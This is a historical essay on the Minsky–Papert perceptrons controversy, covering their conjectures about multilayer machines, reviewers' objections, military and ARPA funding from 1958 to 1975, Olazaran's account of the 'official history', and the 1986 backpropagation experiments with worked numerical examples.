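Minsky and Papert said in 1967 that they did not understand multilayer machines very well, and that their section on the subject posed problems more than it solved them. Gamba machines solve parity and the AND/OR example easily, but Minsky and Papert were "quite certain" that it was misleading to infer from this that the machines escape the other limits too. They expected Gamba machines to be good at tasks such as recognising printed characters, but to do very poorly on connectedness, symmetry and other abstract properties. They thought that lenses and photographic transparencies could compute the inner sums cheaply.

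A Gamba machine can test whether a figure is connected by looking for a closed curve of dark squares with lit squares both inside and outside it. If the figure does not touch the edge of the retina, such a curve exists exactly when the figure is in pieces. This method takes a few inner units for each possible curve, and the number of curves grows exponentially with the size of the retina. Minsky and Papert conjectured that no Gamba machine could do much better. They also doubted that one could recognise convex figures with significantly fewer units than an order-3 perceptron uses.

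The book's best-known remark about machines with more layers is in its last chapter, which Liu describes as mostly interpretation. In the passage, which Olazaran reproduces, Minsky and Papert praised the perceptron for its linearity, its learning theorem and its simplicity as a kind of parallel computation, but saw no reason to think that multilayer machines would share these virtues. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem, or a profound reason why there is none.

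Olazaran compares these last remarks to an insurance policy that would protect Minsky and Papert if somebody later found a learning method. That may be unfair, since they also accurately described what was still unknown. But "sterile" is a strong word for a guess, and it is unclear from the passage whether the word means that such machines would be weak, that they could not learn, or that there would be no interesting theorems about them.

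Minsky and Papert were more specific in 1971, in the yearly report of Project MAC, the MIT programme that included their laboratory's work. They wrote that virtually nothing was known about what Gamba machines could compute, but that they believed such a machine could do little more than a low-order perceptron. Taken literally, this conflicts with their own parity machine, since no predicate has a higher order than parity. They may have had only geometric properties in mind.

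Nobody had found an attractive version of the convergence theorem for machines with several layers. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) suspected that the difficulty was "fundamental", meaning that no algorithm could find solutions for such machines by a series of small local improvements. They said they could not prove this, or even state it in a properly technical way.

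### The missing learning theorem

Minsky and Papert were right that nobody had a good method for training two layers, as Rosenblatt and Widrow had both found. Rosenblatt had a convergence theorem for his probabilistic procedure, but it gave no useful estimate of how long training would take.

Minsky and Papert had also criticized the convergence theorem for one layer, because they thought the speed of learning was what mattered. By that standard, the lack of a convergence theorem for several layers was weak evidence against such machines, since a method without a guarantee might still be fast on the problems people care about.

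Megiddo later proved that separating points with two planes is NP-complete. This gives Minsky and Papert's suspicion some support, but it does not rule out a method that works by small steps and usually succeeds.

### Counting the possible predicates

Minsky and Papert also argued that the predicates small Gamba machines can compute, such as parity, must be exceptions. There are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ predicates on n points, far too many for small machines to compute them all.

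The argument is correct. The counting formula in the section on error correction implies that a Gamba machine with M inner units can compute at most about 2 to the power of M(n² + n) predicates, over all possible settings of its weights. M must therefore be at least about 2ⁿ/(n² + n) for the machine to be able to compute every predicate. This is about 2,500 units for 20 points and more than 10¹¹⁵ for 400 points, and nearly all predicates need about that many.

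But the same argument applies to every other kind of machine. Computer programs of a million bits cannot compute most predicates on 20 points either, because there are too few such programs. This does not mean that computers are bad at parity. Most predicates are arbitrary lists of answers with no short description, while the ones people care about can usually be described in a sentence. Minsky and Papert's own program for connectedness is short. Counting therefore gives no reason to think that connectedness needs an enormous Gamba machine. To show that, they would have needed a proof about connectedness itself.

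### Replies from reviewers

Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, began his 1969 review in *Science* with "This is a great book." The psychologist Earl Hunt pointed out that people also find XOR hard to learn in experiments on forming concepts.

H. D. Block, the Cornell mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, raised the most detailed objections in 1970. He thought the book's title was "seriously misleading" because the book covered only a very limited class of machines. In a passage that Olazaran quotes, he wrote that a perceptron enthusiast would be more interested in machines with several layers, feedback and connections within a layer. Researchers had studied the simple perceptron first because its convergence theorem showed that adaptive networks could improve at all. They saw it as "a temporary handhold", but Minsky and Papert had treated it as the final structure.

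Block had a good case about the name. Rosenblatt used "perceptron" for a large family of networks, and "simple perceptron" for the kind that Minsky and Papert analysed. Minsky and Papert used the word for any machine that takes a weighted vote of partial predicates, and said that they had chosen it in recognition of Rosenblatt's pioneering work. Their definition is narrower than his because it allows only one vote and no feedback, but broader because the partial predicates can be anything. They listed randomly wired perceptrons, the kind that Rosenblatt's group had studied most, as one family among five. The theorems about order apply to the Mark I, whose association units had few connections, but not to the machines with several adjustable layers that Rosenblatt was already describing in 1962.

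Block also argued that parity and connectedness were the wrong tests. Nobody can see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even. The book's cover showed two patterns, one connected and one not, that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. Block wrote that Rosenblatt wanted to match human perception and would tend to disapprove of a machine that went beyond it.

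This reply is fair for parity but less convincing for connectedness. The patterns on the book's cover are unusually difficult, but people see immediately that two separate blobs are two things. Rosenblatt had named separating figure from ground as one of his two most baffling problems. Olazaran observes that neural network researchers tended to appeal to the brain when their machines ran into trouble, and to care less about biology when the machines worked.

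Widrow told Olazaran that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove "it couldn't do anything". He considered the mathematics good but irrelevant, since his group was already working on more sophisticated networks. He was right that the theorems about order did not limit his Madaline, in which every adaline received all the inputs. But his group never managed to train both layers of a network, so he could not show that the extra layers were of much use.

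Jan Mycielski, who reviewed the book for mathematicians in 1972, admired its theorems but rejected Minsky and Papert's distrust of the search for one simple machine that could do everything. He argued that nobody had found anything like the laws of thermodynamics that would rule out a large but simply describable mechanism as intelligent as a human being.

### How XOR became a verdict on networks

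XOR was an old example by 1969, and Minsky and Papert thought it almost trivial. The impossibility results they previewed in the book's introduction are about connectedness.

Berkeley (1997), in *A Revisionist History of Connectionism*, recounts the usual story, in which Minsky and Papert showed that a perceptron cannot compute parity. Parity for two points is XOR, so a perceptron cannot learn XOR. In this story, they concluded that perceptrons and their extensions were a sterile direction for research. Berkeley calls the standard history, which includes this story, selective and in some respects "down right misleading".

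Two steps in the story are wrong. As the first section showed, a single-layer perceptron can compute XOR if one of its fixed units takes input from both points, and almost any real machine with so small a retina would have such a unit. The parity theorem becomes important when there are hundreds of points, but XOR is much easier to draw, so it replaced the theorem in the story. Lehigh University's exhibit still lists XOR among the main flaws the book identified. The story also presents the remark about sterility as a conclusion from the theorem, but Minsky and Papert offered it as a guess about other machines.

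The word "perceptron" added to the confusion because it could mean a single threshold unit, the Mark I, or any neural network. Few readers checked the book, which Minsky described in 1994 as "often cited but never read". Liu uses this remark to introduce his own reading of it. Olazaran argues that neural network researchers had a defensible position until the controversy ended.

Minsky knew that networks in general were not weak. Berkeley notes that he had published a proof that some neural net can simulate any finite-state machine. Such nets can have loops, which return signals to units they have already passed through. But Minsky did not accept that layered networks without loops had escaped the limits. In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in 2011, he said that such a network could not count the objects in a picture. He called the belief that a different way of training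 had overcome this a "false rumor", and blamed it for a lack of progress in understanding layered networks. However, the two-layer parity machine in his own 1967 paper has no loops and depends on counting lit points, and by Rosenblatt's theorem some network without loops can count the objects on any fixed retina. Neither result shows how many units a network would need to count objects.

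## Money and research direction, 1958 to 1975

By the time Minsky and Papert published their book in 1969, two of the three groups that had built learning machines had moved on to other work. Only Rosenblatt's group was still building perceptrons, and he was short of money. The book therefore caused less of the decline than the usual account claims. Explaining the rest requires knowing who paid for the machines and when the sponsors and builders lost interest.

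### The Navy, the Army and ARPA

The US armed forces paid for research on both sides of the argument. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) funded Minsky's learning machine in 1951, and ONR and the Air Force supported his early work at MIT, according to an article on early AI in Communications of the ACM. ONR's contract for the perceptron, with Rosenblatt's laboratory in Buffalo, began in July 1957, according to Rosenblatt's 1962 book. ONR also paid for the SRI group's first small project.

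Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for ONR's perceptron money, told Olazaran that the office rarely supported big projects and mainly helped important scientists get started. Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, put its funding in the 1960s at $40,000 or $50,000 a project. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could spend hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions, on a single project.

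The Defense Department set up ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Technology's Stories describes it as the main funder of AI through the field's first two booms. In the early 1960s, ARPA began to concentrate its AI money on a few "centres of excellence", chiefly MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, all of them working on symbolic AI. James Fleck, a historian of AI whom Olazaran cites, estimated that ARPA provided about 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964.

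The Army paid for Minos, the SRI machine, under two contracts, one from April 1960 to May 1963 and the other from June 1963 to January 1966. The work was officially titled "Graphical data processing research study and experimental investigation", with no mention of neural networks or learning.

| Years | Sponsor | Recipient | Sum, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | ONR | Minsky and Edmonds, Harvard | A couple of thousand dollars |
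| From July 1957 | ONR | Rosenblatt, perceptron | About $40,000–50,000, by Denicoff's account of ONR's usual scale |
| April 1960 to January 1966 | Army | SRI, Minos | Not known |
| From the early 1960s | ARPA | MIT, Carnegie, Stanford | Hundreds of thousands to millions |
| From about 1966, for six or seven years | ARPA | SRI, Shakey the robot | Not known |

Funding for AI also paid for computers. Fleck thought that the cost of adequate machines effectively barred other groups from competing with the centres that ARPA supported. The SRI group did not get a digital computer until June 1964, more than four years into the Minos project. Before that, it could test ideas about learning only by building them in hardware. Rosen remembered having to make "all the bits and pieces" from scratch.

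These sums are less certain than the dates of the contracts. Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, said in 1971 that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants, several times Denicoff's figure. Both figures may be right, since O'Brien counted grants from several agencies for all of Rosenblatt's research, while Denicoff spoke only for ONR. But O'Brien was speaking at a memorial tribute, and Denicoff was recalling events more than 20 years old. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, treats ARPA's role in AI as pivotal, but it also drew little on the funding agencies' own records. The difference in scale between ONR and ARPA is therefore better established than any single sum.

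### Minsky and Rosenblatt

Minsky and Rosenblatt had known each other since they were students at the Bronx High School of Science. In the late 1950s and early 1960s they argued publicly at scientific conferences. Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed many AI researchers for a history of the field, reported that people in computing remembered these quarrels as "great spectator sport". Part of the argument was about the convergence theorem. Once Minsky accepted the theorem, he started to ask what perceptrons could not do.

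Other rivals objected to Rosenblatt's manner and his publicity. An unnamed scientist told McCorduck that he was "a press agent's dream" and "a real medicine man". Leon Harmon, who had worked on John von Neumann's early computer at Princeton, was still angry years later that the Smithsonian had put a perceptron on display beside it. But W. W. Bledsoe, a computer scientist in Texas, said that Rosenblatt charmed at least as many people as he irritated, and included himself among those charmed.

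Some of this anger was directed at the Navy. Yovits told Olazaran that many people at MIT thought ONR was not scientific enough in choosing projects and disparaged much of what it did for Rosenblatt. He said this was unfair. ONR had welcomed press coverage that rivals held against Rosenblatt, because a government office has to show the public what it is paying for.

Symbolic AI researchers were no more modest. Technology's Stories calls all the AI pioneers "consummate promise makers" and argues that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's predictions in the late 1950s helped shape the field. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would arrive within three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The article was about SRI's robot, and Rosen thought it contained "a lot of rubbish" but was pleased with the attention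 it brought. Exaggeration alone therefore cannot explain why sponsors abandoned perceptrons and kept funding symbolic AI.

Rosen, a competitor of Minsky's, suspected that Minsky was hostile because he had got nowhere with neural networks and was upset to see someone else become famous for them. Minsky described his motives differently.

### What Minsky and Papert wanted

Papert came to MIT in 1963, after several years of studying learning with the psychologist Jean Piaget in Geneva. According to Papert, he and Minsky had met at a conference where they happened to give very similar papers on what perceptron-like machines could do.

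Accounts differ on when Minsky and Papert decided to write a book. Olazaran dates the decision to about the time of Papert's arrival. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural network researchers were getting worried, because they wanted money for bigger machines and "they didn't seem to be going anywhere". He said he and Papert tried to work out the theory then. In a 1981 *New Yorker* profile, Jeremy Bernstein wrote that the pair set out "to kill the perceptron, or, at least, to establish its limitations". Minsky thought of this as a service to other AI researchers.

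Minsky and Papert gave an intellectual motive in *Perceptrons*, writing that they felt a "therapeutic compulsion" to stop a misconception from taking hold in engineering and AI. Many people were attracted to the idea that a network stores what it learns throughout its structure instead of in any one place. Minsky and Papert thought this gave the machines a "mystique", and that similar ideas about the mind as an indivisible whole had already harmed biology and psychology.

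In 1988 Papert admitted to hostility and said that he and Minsky did the research partly because they believed misleading attempts at practical applications were using up money and effort. But he insisted that they mostly wanted to ask what neural networks were good for, whereas other researchers had been asking whether they were good. By his count, more than half the book is about surprising things that perceptrons can do.

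The book's contents partly bear this out. It proves that perceptrons can recognise convex figures with partial predicates of three points, which would have been unnecessary if the only aim were to discredit them. But Papert acknowledged both a wish to redirect funding and a serious interest in the mathematics. These motives don't affect whether the proofs are correct. They matter more for the guesses about multilayer machines, which Minsky and Papert did not prove.

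Papert also blamed the way research was funded. He wrote that by 1969 sponsors' demands had pushed AI researchers towards quick results and encouraged claims that an investment would pay off well beyond the immediate project. People in such a field wanted to know which approach was right for everything, so they took an analysis of what one kind of machine could not do as a verdict on all related machines.

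### When the arguments reached the field

Minsky's objections were public long before 1969. He had raised them in the conference debates and in his 1961 survey.

The proofs came later, in the 1967 paper and the 1968 preprint chapter. Minsky and Papert had delayed the book because they kept finding loose ends as they wrote. Papert recalled that it sometimes took "years of struggle" to prove one of their intuitions or discover that it was wrong. Anyone who gave up neural networks in 1965 may well have heard Minsky's arguments, but had probably not seen the theorems in print.

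### Four explanations against the dates

The decline at Stanford University and SRI began before the book appeared, contrary to the popular explanation that the book caused it. Widrow's student Hoff left Stanford in about 1965 or 1966, and by then Widrow was already turning to adaptive filters. The Army's last contract for Minos ended in January 1966. Minsky himself told Olazaran that SRI was a good example of a group that had given up perceptrons by the mid-1960s.

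Minsky had given Bernstein a different account in 1981. He said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book "put a stop to those", and that no other significant paper appeared for ten years. He thought that he and Papert had been too thorough, solving all the easy problems and leaving nothing for students to do.

Minsky's numbers are hard to rely on. *Perceptrons* mentions perhaps a hundred groups that experimented with perceptrons, but Minsky later told Olazaran that there were maybe thousands of projects. If a hundred groups had published 3,000 papers, they would have averaged 30 each, which is possible but high. A total for the years up to 1969 also doesn't show whether publication stopped when the book appeared or had been falling since 1965. Significant work followed in the 1970s, so the claim that none did is wrong.

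The book probably kept more people out of the field than it drove away. Stephen Grossberg, a mathematician who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975 and worked on neural networks throughout, later described Minsky and Papert's "intellectual indifference and political hostility" to his results. He said that everyone who managed to work on neural networks in those years could attest to the dampening effect. He had reason to feel aggrieved, but his account is firsthand.

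Rosen thought Minsky's arguments damaged perceptron research before the book appeared. He told Olazaran that Minsky and his colleagues considered the work at SRI a waste of time, and that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Minsky had direct access to the group, since he had consulted for SRI a couple of times and knew about Minos. Olazaran's other interviewees also remembered the arguments having an important effect by the mid-1960s.

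The contracts suggest a weaker effect. In June 1963, two years after Minsky published his doubts, the Army gave SRI a second contract for Minos, so those doubts did not stop this sponsor, or at least not quickly. Minsky also recalled that he and Papert turned to the theory when the machines already seemed to be going nowhere. His criticism could have hastened SRI's decision, but the group already knew the difficulties from watching Minos struggle for years.

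It is easier to document that sponsors had already chosen symbolic AI. ARPA was supporting its centres of excellence by the early 1960s. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers, because they judged that approach's progress "barely discernible". Rosen's group took a year and a half to two years to persuade ARPA to fund a robot. Rosen said that they had to win over people there who disliked perceptrons, which the group was known for.

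Denicoff said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* appeared, "that I know for a fact", and that he had no success with ARPA or the National Science Foundation. Denicoff's explanation was that Rosenblatt did not offer a large enough practical pay-off. Rosenblatt's politics may also have hurt him with military sponsors. Yovits recalled that Rosenblatt had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance, although ONR worked with him anyway.

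More money probably would not have changed much. ARPA had never given any money, so it had none to withdraw, and Widrow did not mention funding among his reasons for leaving. Yovits was not sure what Rosenblatt would have done with a larger budget. "A large machine in my opinion would have been pointless," he said. Denicoff also warned against concluding that money would have brought progress. He believed that any programme makes 80 or 90% of its progress within a few years, after which sponsors move on to something newer. Both men were defending their own office's decisions, but they had been sympathetic to Rosenblatt's work.

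The remaining explanation, that progress on the machines had stalled, fits the dates best for Widrow and SRI. Both groups stopped at about the same time, and the main technical reason was that they had no way to train more than one layer.

The cost of hardware was probably a smaller obstacle than the missing learning rule. Yovits pointed out that Rosenblatt was working long before very large-scale integration, which put hundreds of thousands of components on one chip in the 1980s, and a perceptron big enough to be useful would have cost a great deal. But testing a learning rule does not take a big machine. A net of three threshold units for XOR has nine adjustable weights, counting the thresholds, while Minos had 6,600. Researchers could afford to try out rules for two layers and did so.

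The stall and the sponsors' preferences also reinforced each other. A group without results had little to show ARPA, and without ARPA's money it was less likely to get a good computer for its research. Rosen mentions both pressures on the SRI group in his account of its decision.

### Rosenblatt's last projects

Rosenblatt moved from the Buffalo laboratory to Cornell University's campus in Ithaca in 1959. During the 1960s he also ran experiments to test whether memories could be transferred from one rat to another, and he was interested in detecting planets around other stars by measuring the stars' light.

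Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died. O'Brien told Olazaran about a machine called Tobermory, named after the talking cat in a short story by Saki. Rosenblatt wanted it to see, hear and speak, so that if a mouse ran across the room, the machine could name it from its white body, long tail and squeak. The equipment filled a large room. A sponsor who wanted results would have preferred a modest, well-defined project. O'Brien said admiringly that Rosenblatt would never choose a small problem that promised a result in a year or two, "as prudent professors do".

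Rosenblatt's money ran out as the rules on military research became stricter. The Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 required the research the Pentagon funded to be directly relevant to a military need. O'Brien called Rosenblatt a victim of the amendment and said his money had "melted like summer snow". But the amendment can explain only the last part of his difficulties, because growth in American science funding had slowed from about 1965, and Denicoff dated Rosenblatt's failure to attract larger grants to before 1969.

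Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in Chesapeake Bay on 11 July 1971, his 43rd birthday. Olazaran found very little evidence of his personal reaction to Minsky and Papert's book. Block's 1970 review of the book is the closest thing to a reply from Rosenblatt's group. A 2025 book by Dobson and Mosteirin uses photographs and a friend's memories to show more of Rosenblatt's private life, which accounts of his quarrel with Minsky usually leave out.

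### Cuts in AI and survivors in neural networks

People often confuse symbolic AI's funding troubles in the 1970s with the decline of neural networks. In 1973 the mathematician Sir James Lighthill reported on AI to Britain's Science Research Council. He divided the field into advanced automation (including symbolic AI), computer-based research on the brain and nervous system, and robotics. He concluded that automation would succeed only in close contact with engineering, and brain research only in close contact with psychology and neurobiology. He saw no future for robotics as a separate subject.

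The cuts that followed the Lighthill report in Britain fell mainly on robotics. American sponsors then reduced their robotics funding too, and Shakey was among the projects affected. By then ARPA also wanted AI research with clearer military uses. Lighthill gave brain modelling as much attention as symbolic AI, which Olazaran takes as a sign that neural network research was still fairly strong in Britain. The report therefore cannot have affected neural network research the way it affected robotics.

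Researchers who stayed with neural networks mostly worked at a distance from AI. The organisers of the 1973 conference on AI decided not to accept papers on pattern recognition, the task for which engineers had built most of the early machines. Neural networks found a place in psychology and neuroscience instead. Olazaran's incomplete list for the 1970s names as many people in Europe as in the United States:

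- In Europe, Christoph von der Malsburg, David Willshaw, Teuvo Kohonen, Geoffrey Hinton and Igor Aleksander.
- In the United States, Grossberg, Michael Arbib, James Anderson, Jack Cowan and Leon Cooper.
- In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari.

Several researchers, including Anderson, Kohonen and Willshaw, studied associative memory, in which a network retrieves a stored pattern when it receives a related one or only part of the original. The simplest version uses Hebb's idea directly. Suppose pattern A, (1, 1, −1, −1), should produce +1 and pattern B, (1, −1, 1, −1), should produce −1. The weights start at zero. For each pattern, each weight changes by its input multiplied by the desired output. After A the weights are (1, 1, −1, −1), and after B they are (0, 2, −2, 0). The weighted sum is then 4 for A and −4 for B, so both signs are correct.

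This rule uses each pattern only once and does not correct errors. If the first and third inputs of A are missing, the sum is still 2, so the network recalls the right answer from half the pattern. A and B don't interfere with each other only because they are unrelated (multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero). Similar patterns interfere in the weights, and a network that stores many of them makes errors. Psychologists found this attractive as a model of human memory, which also works from fragments and confuses similar things.

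In 1973 von der Malsburg published a model of how a network can organise itself without a teacher. He and Willshaw later used similar ideas to explain how neighbouring cells in one sheet of nerve tissue come to connect with neighbouring cells in another.

Others left neural network research, including David Marr, a British theorist who had published models of brain networks between 1969 and 1971. He moved to machine vision, where he worked alongside symbolic AI researchers. He wrote that studying neurons was not enough to understand vision, because one first had to work out what information a visual system must compute. His argument was about explanation in general and did not depend on the limits of perceptrons.

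### The "official history"

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) developed his thesis's explanation of how theorems about one kind of machine came to be seen as proof that a whole approach had failed. He distinguished the specialists' debate from the official version, which the rest of the field accepted. Specialists could draw different conclusions from the same theorems. Minsky and Papert took the limits of one layer as a reason to look elsewhere, while Block took them as a reason to study more layers. In the official version, Minsky and Papert had shown that progress with neural networks was impossible, so researchers had to abandon the approach.

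Olazaran argued that this version came from the rise of symbolic AI, which had gained money, institutions and authority by the late 1960s and benefited from the belief that it had no serious rival. In 1976 Newell and Simon proposed that manipulating symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, and counted "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for this. Newell later wrote that symbolic AI had essentially emerged by 1965, but that he could not find an event to mark the date. Olazaran suggested the crisis in neural networks as that event.

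The official version has lasted. A 2020 essay published by Triple Ampersand uses Olazaran's distinction and surveys how often present-day writing on AI repeats that version. It also describes a common belief that the book led to a decade and a half without AI research. This belief is less accurate than the claim about neural networks, because ARPA was funding symbolic AI for most of that time.

Olazaran's account relies on a principle from the sociology of science that the winning side's technical superiority cannot explain why a controversy ended, because the ending settles which side is superior. Applied strictly, this goes too far. Widrow stopped trying to train two layers because he had repeatedly failed, and the dispute with Minsky had no bearing on whether his procedure worked. The principle more convincingly explains how researchers interpreted the failure. In 1969 the lack of a learning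 rule could justify either searching for longer or giving up, and the money and prestige of symbolic AI made giving up seem sensible.

Olazaran's interviews also have a weakness, since by 1989 everyone involved had a reputation to protect. In 1981 Minsky had claimed that the book stopped perceptron research. In 1988 he reportedly regretted its "chilling effect" at a conference, and Papert stressed how much of it favoured perceptrons. By then the book looked less like a victory than it had in 1981. The contract dates do not have this problem, and they support Olazaran's view that the crisis came before the book.

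Some recent historians, including two discussed in Communications of the ACM, question whether the contest between neural networks and symbolic AI deserves so much attention. Johnnie Penn objects that the affectionate phrase "good old-fashioned AI", often used for the symbolic approach, makes that approach's military origins look apolitical. Yarden Katz argues that the apparent technical breaks in AI's history distract from how steadily the field has served military purposes. The contracts partly support Katz, since the Navy, the Army, the Air Force and ARPA between them funded Rosenblatt, SRI and Minsky. But the choice between approaches still determined whether researchers worked on a Navy grant of about $50,000 or shared ARPA's millions.

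## Backpropagation and the second argument, 1986 to 1988

The sudden jump in a threshold unit's output was a large part of what stopped Rosenblatt and Widrow from training two layers. In the mid-1980s several researchers got past this by replacing the jump with a smooth curve. The version that caught on came from David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams at the University of California, San Diego, and Geoffrey Hinton at Carnegie-Mellon University. Their 1985 report, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, presented it as a generalisation of the Widrow-Hoff rule. The report became a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the main book of the new neural network researchers, who called themselves connectionists. *Nature* published a short account by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*.

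### A slope for every weight

The usual smooth curve is the logistic function, f(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). It gives 0.05 for a sum of −3, 0.5 for a sum of 0 and 0.95 for a sum of 3. Its slope is f(1 − f).

A simple example is a network with inputs xᵢ, one layer of hidden units (units between the inputs and the output) and one output unit. Hidden unit j outputs hⱼ = f(Σ vⱼᵢxᵢ), and the output unit gives y = f(Σ wⱼhⱼ). A constant input to every unit replaces its threshold. If the correct output is t, the error is E = ½(t − y)². Training changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces E.

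1. *Weights into the output unit.* Raising wⱼ slightly raises the output unit's sum by hⱼ times as much. The slope y(1 − y) converts this into a change in y, and the error falls in proportion to t − y. So wⱼ should change in proportion to δhⱼ, where δ = (t − y)y(1 − y).
2. *Weights into a hidden unit.* Raising vⱼᵢ slightly raises the hidden unit's sum by xᵢ times as much. The slope hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) converts this into a change in hⱼ, and the weight wⱼ carries it to the output unit. So vⱼᵢ should change in proportion to δⱼxᵢ, where δⱼ = δwⱼhⱼ(1 − hⱼ).

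The second formula gives the hidden unit's error, which nobody in the 1960s could calculate. Rosenblatt had guessed it from the sign of the outgoing weight and a random draw. Suppose the right answer is 1, y and hⱼ are both 0.5, and wⱼ is 2. Then δ is 0.125 and δⱼ is 0.0625. If each step is half the calculated amount, the weight from an active input to the hidden unit rises by about 0.03.

With more layers, each hidden unit multiplies the error of every unit it feeds by the connecting weight, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the slope of its own activation function. The calculation runs backwards from the output, hence the name backpropagation. It takes about as much work as computing the output.

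If all the weights start equal, the hidden units receive identical errors and stay identical, a problem Rosenblatt had found in 1962. Rumelhart and colleagues avoided it by starting with small random weights. They also used target outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, because a logistic unit can reach 1 or 0 only with infinite weights.

Others had found the rule before Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. The three credited David Parker, who had independently derived a similar rule that he called "learning-logic", and Yann Le Cun, who published a roughly similar scheme in Paris in 1985. Paul Werbos had described the method in his Harvard doctoral thesis in 1974. In 1970 the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa had published the general technique for calculating slopes backwards through a computation, and control engineers had used a form of it to plan flight paths since about 1960. The people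 who gave up on layered networks in 1965 could have worked out every part of the method.

Rumelhart and colleagues added evidence that the method worked. Following a slope downhill can end in a local minimum, where every small step makes things worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Minsky and Papert had suspected in 1971 that small local improvements could never train machines with several layers. The 1985 experiments directly tested that suspicion.

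### The experiments

| Task | Hidden units | Times the network saw each pattern | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1, with inputs also connected to the output | 558 | None |
| XOR | 2, with no direct connections | Varied | 2, out of hundreds of XOR runs |
| Parity of four points | 4 | 2,825 | None reported |
| Symmetry of a row of six points | 2 | 1,208 | None reported |
| Adding two two-digit binary numbers | 2 | Varied | About half |
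| The same addition | 3 | 3,020 | None |

The training counts in the table come from single runs. In the XOR run, the hidden unit learned to come on when both inputs were off, the mirror image of the helper unit described in the first section. Its sum was 2.2 − 6.4x − 6.4y, and the output unit's sum was 6.3 − 4.2x − 4.2y − 9.4h, where h is the hidden unit's output:

| x | y | h | Output unit's sum | Output |
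|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | −2.2 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00 | −2.1 | 0.11 |

Both failed XOR runs ended in the same local minimum. The network answered two of the four patterns correctly and gave 0.5 for the other two, and further training only made the weights larger. Yves Chauvin, a student in the San Diego laboratory, found that the average number of presentations needed to learn XOR fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32.

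When the network learned parity, the number of hidden units that came on equalled the number of dark points, and their weights into the output unit alternated in sign. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that they had not thought of this solution before the network learned it. Minsky and Papert had already described it as the Gamba machine for parity, except that their machine counted lit points.

The symmetry network had to decide whether a row of six points read the same in both directions. Two hidden units were enough for rows of every length that Rumelhart and colleagues tried. If the first hidden unit gives the three points on the left weights of 1, 2 and 4, and their mirror images weights of −1, −2 and −4, the weighted sum is zero only for a symmetrical row. The second hidden unit has the opposite weights, so one of the two turns on whenever the row is asymmetrical and switches the output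 off. The learned weights were very close to this 1:2:4 ratio. Minsky and Papert had expected Gamba machines to do very poorly on symmetry, although they may have meant symmetry about any axis.

Addition was the only task on which the network often failed. The answer's middle digit depends on a carry from the lowest digits. In the failed runs, the wrong hidden unit handled the lowest digits, so the other could not receive the carry, and the network output 4 for 3 + 3. With a third hidden unit, it always succeeded.

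Rumelhart and colleagues also trained a network to tell a T from a C, each made of five squares, in any of four orientations. Minsky and Papert had shown that this task is of order 3, because the two shapes have the same distances between pairs of squares. Each hidden unit covered a patch of 3 by 3 points, and all the hidden units had to share one set of weights, so what they learned in one place applied everywhere. The network needed 5,000 to 10,000 presentations of the eight patterns. In the most common solution, each hidden unit stayed on unless part of the letter fell in its patch. A T switched off 21 units, while a C switched off 20 because it is more compact.

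In nearly all these tasks the network trained on every possible pattern, so its success showed that training could find suitable weights, but not that the network could handle new cases. The exception was a task with 25 sequences, each made up of two letters followed by the four digits they determined. After 260 passes through 20 of the sequences, one network with 30 hidden units got four of the other five right, and a second got all five. When the letters could arrive at varying times, training took thousands of passes.

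Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that backpropagation finds a solution "in virtually every case" and that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer machines was "misplaced". They acknowledged that they could not guarantee a solution and had not tried many complex problems.

### Minsky and Papert's reply

In 1988 MIT Press published an expanded edition of *Perceptrons* with a new prologue and epilogue, but no new theorems. Minsky and Papert argued that little of significance had changed since 1969. In their view, perceptron research had faded because nobody could improve on Rosenblatt's learning rule and because the machines could not represent the knowledge that some problems require. They did not accept that their book had caused the decline.

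Minsky and Papert regarded backpropagation as an efficient way to calculate a gradient that left the old problems of gradient descent unsolved. Nobody had a convergence theorem for it. They expected local minima, enormous weights and very slow learning to make it fail on problems of realistic size, and success with two, four or six inputs was not evidence against this.

The published results gave them some grounds for this. Learning XOR took 2,232 examples (558 passes through four patterns), and learning the parity of four points took 45,200, about 20 times as many for twice the inputs. Two runs with different wiring cannot establish a trend. Rumelhart and colleagues tried parity on up to eight points but gave a training count only for four. In the symmetry network, the weights double with each additional pair of points, so on a retina of 400 points the largest weight would be 2¹⁹⁹ times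 the smallest. A designer can avoid this growth by giving each pair two hidden units with weights of 1 and −1, which requires 400 hidden units. The experiments did not show whether training would find that solution on a large retina.

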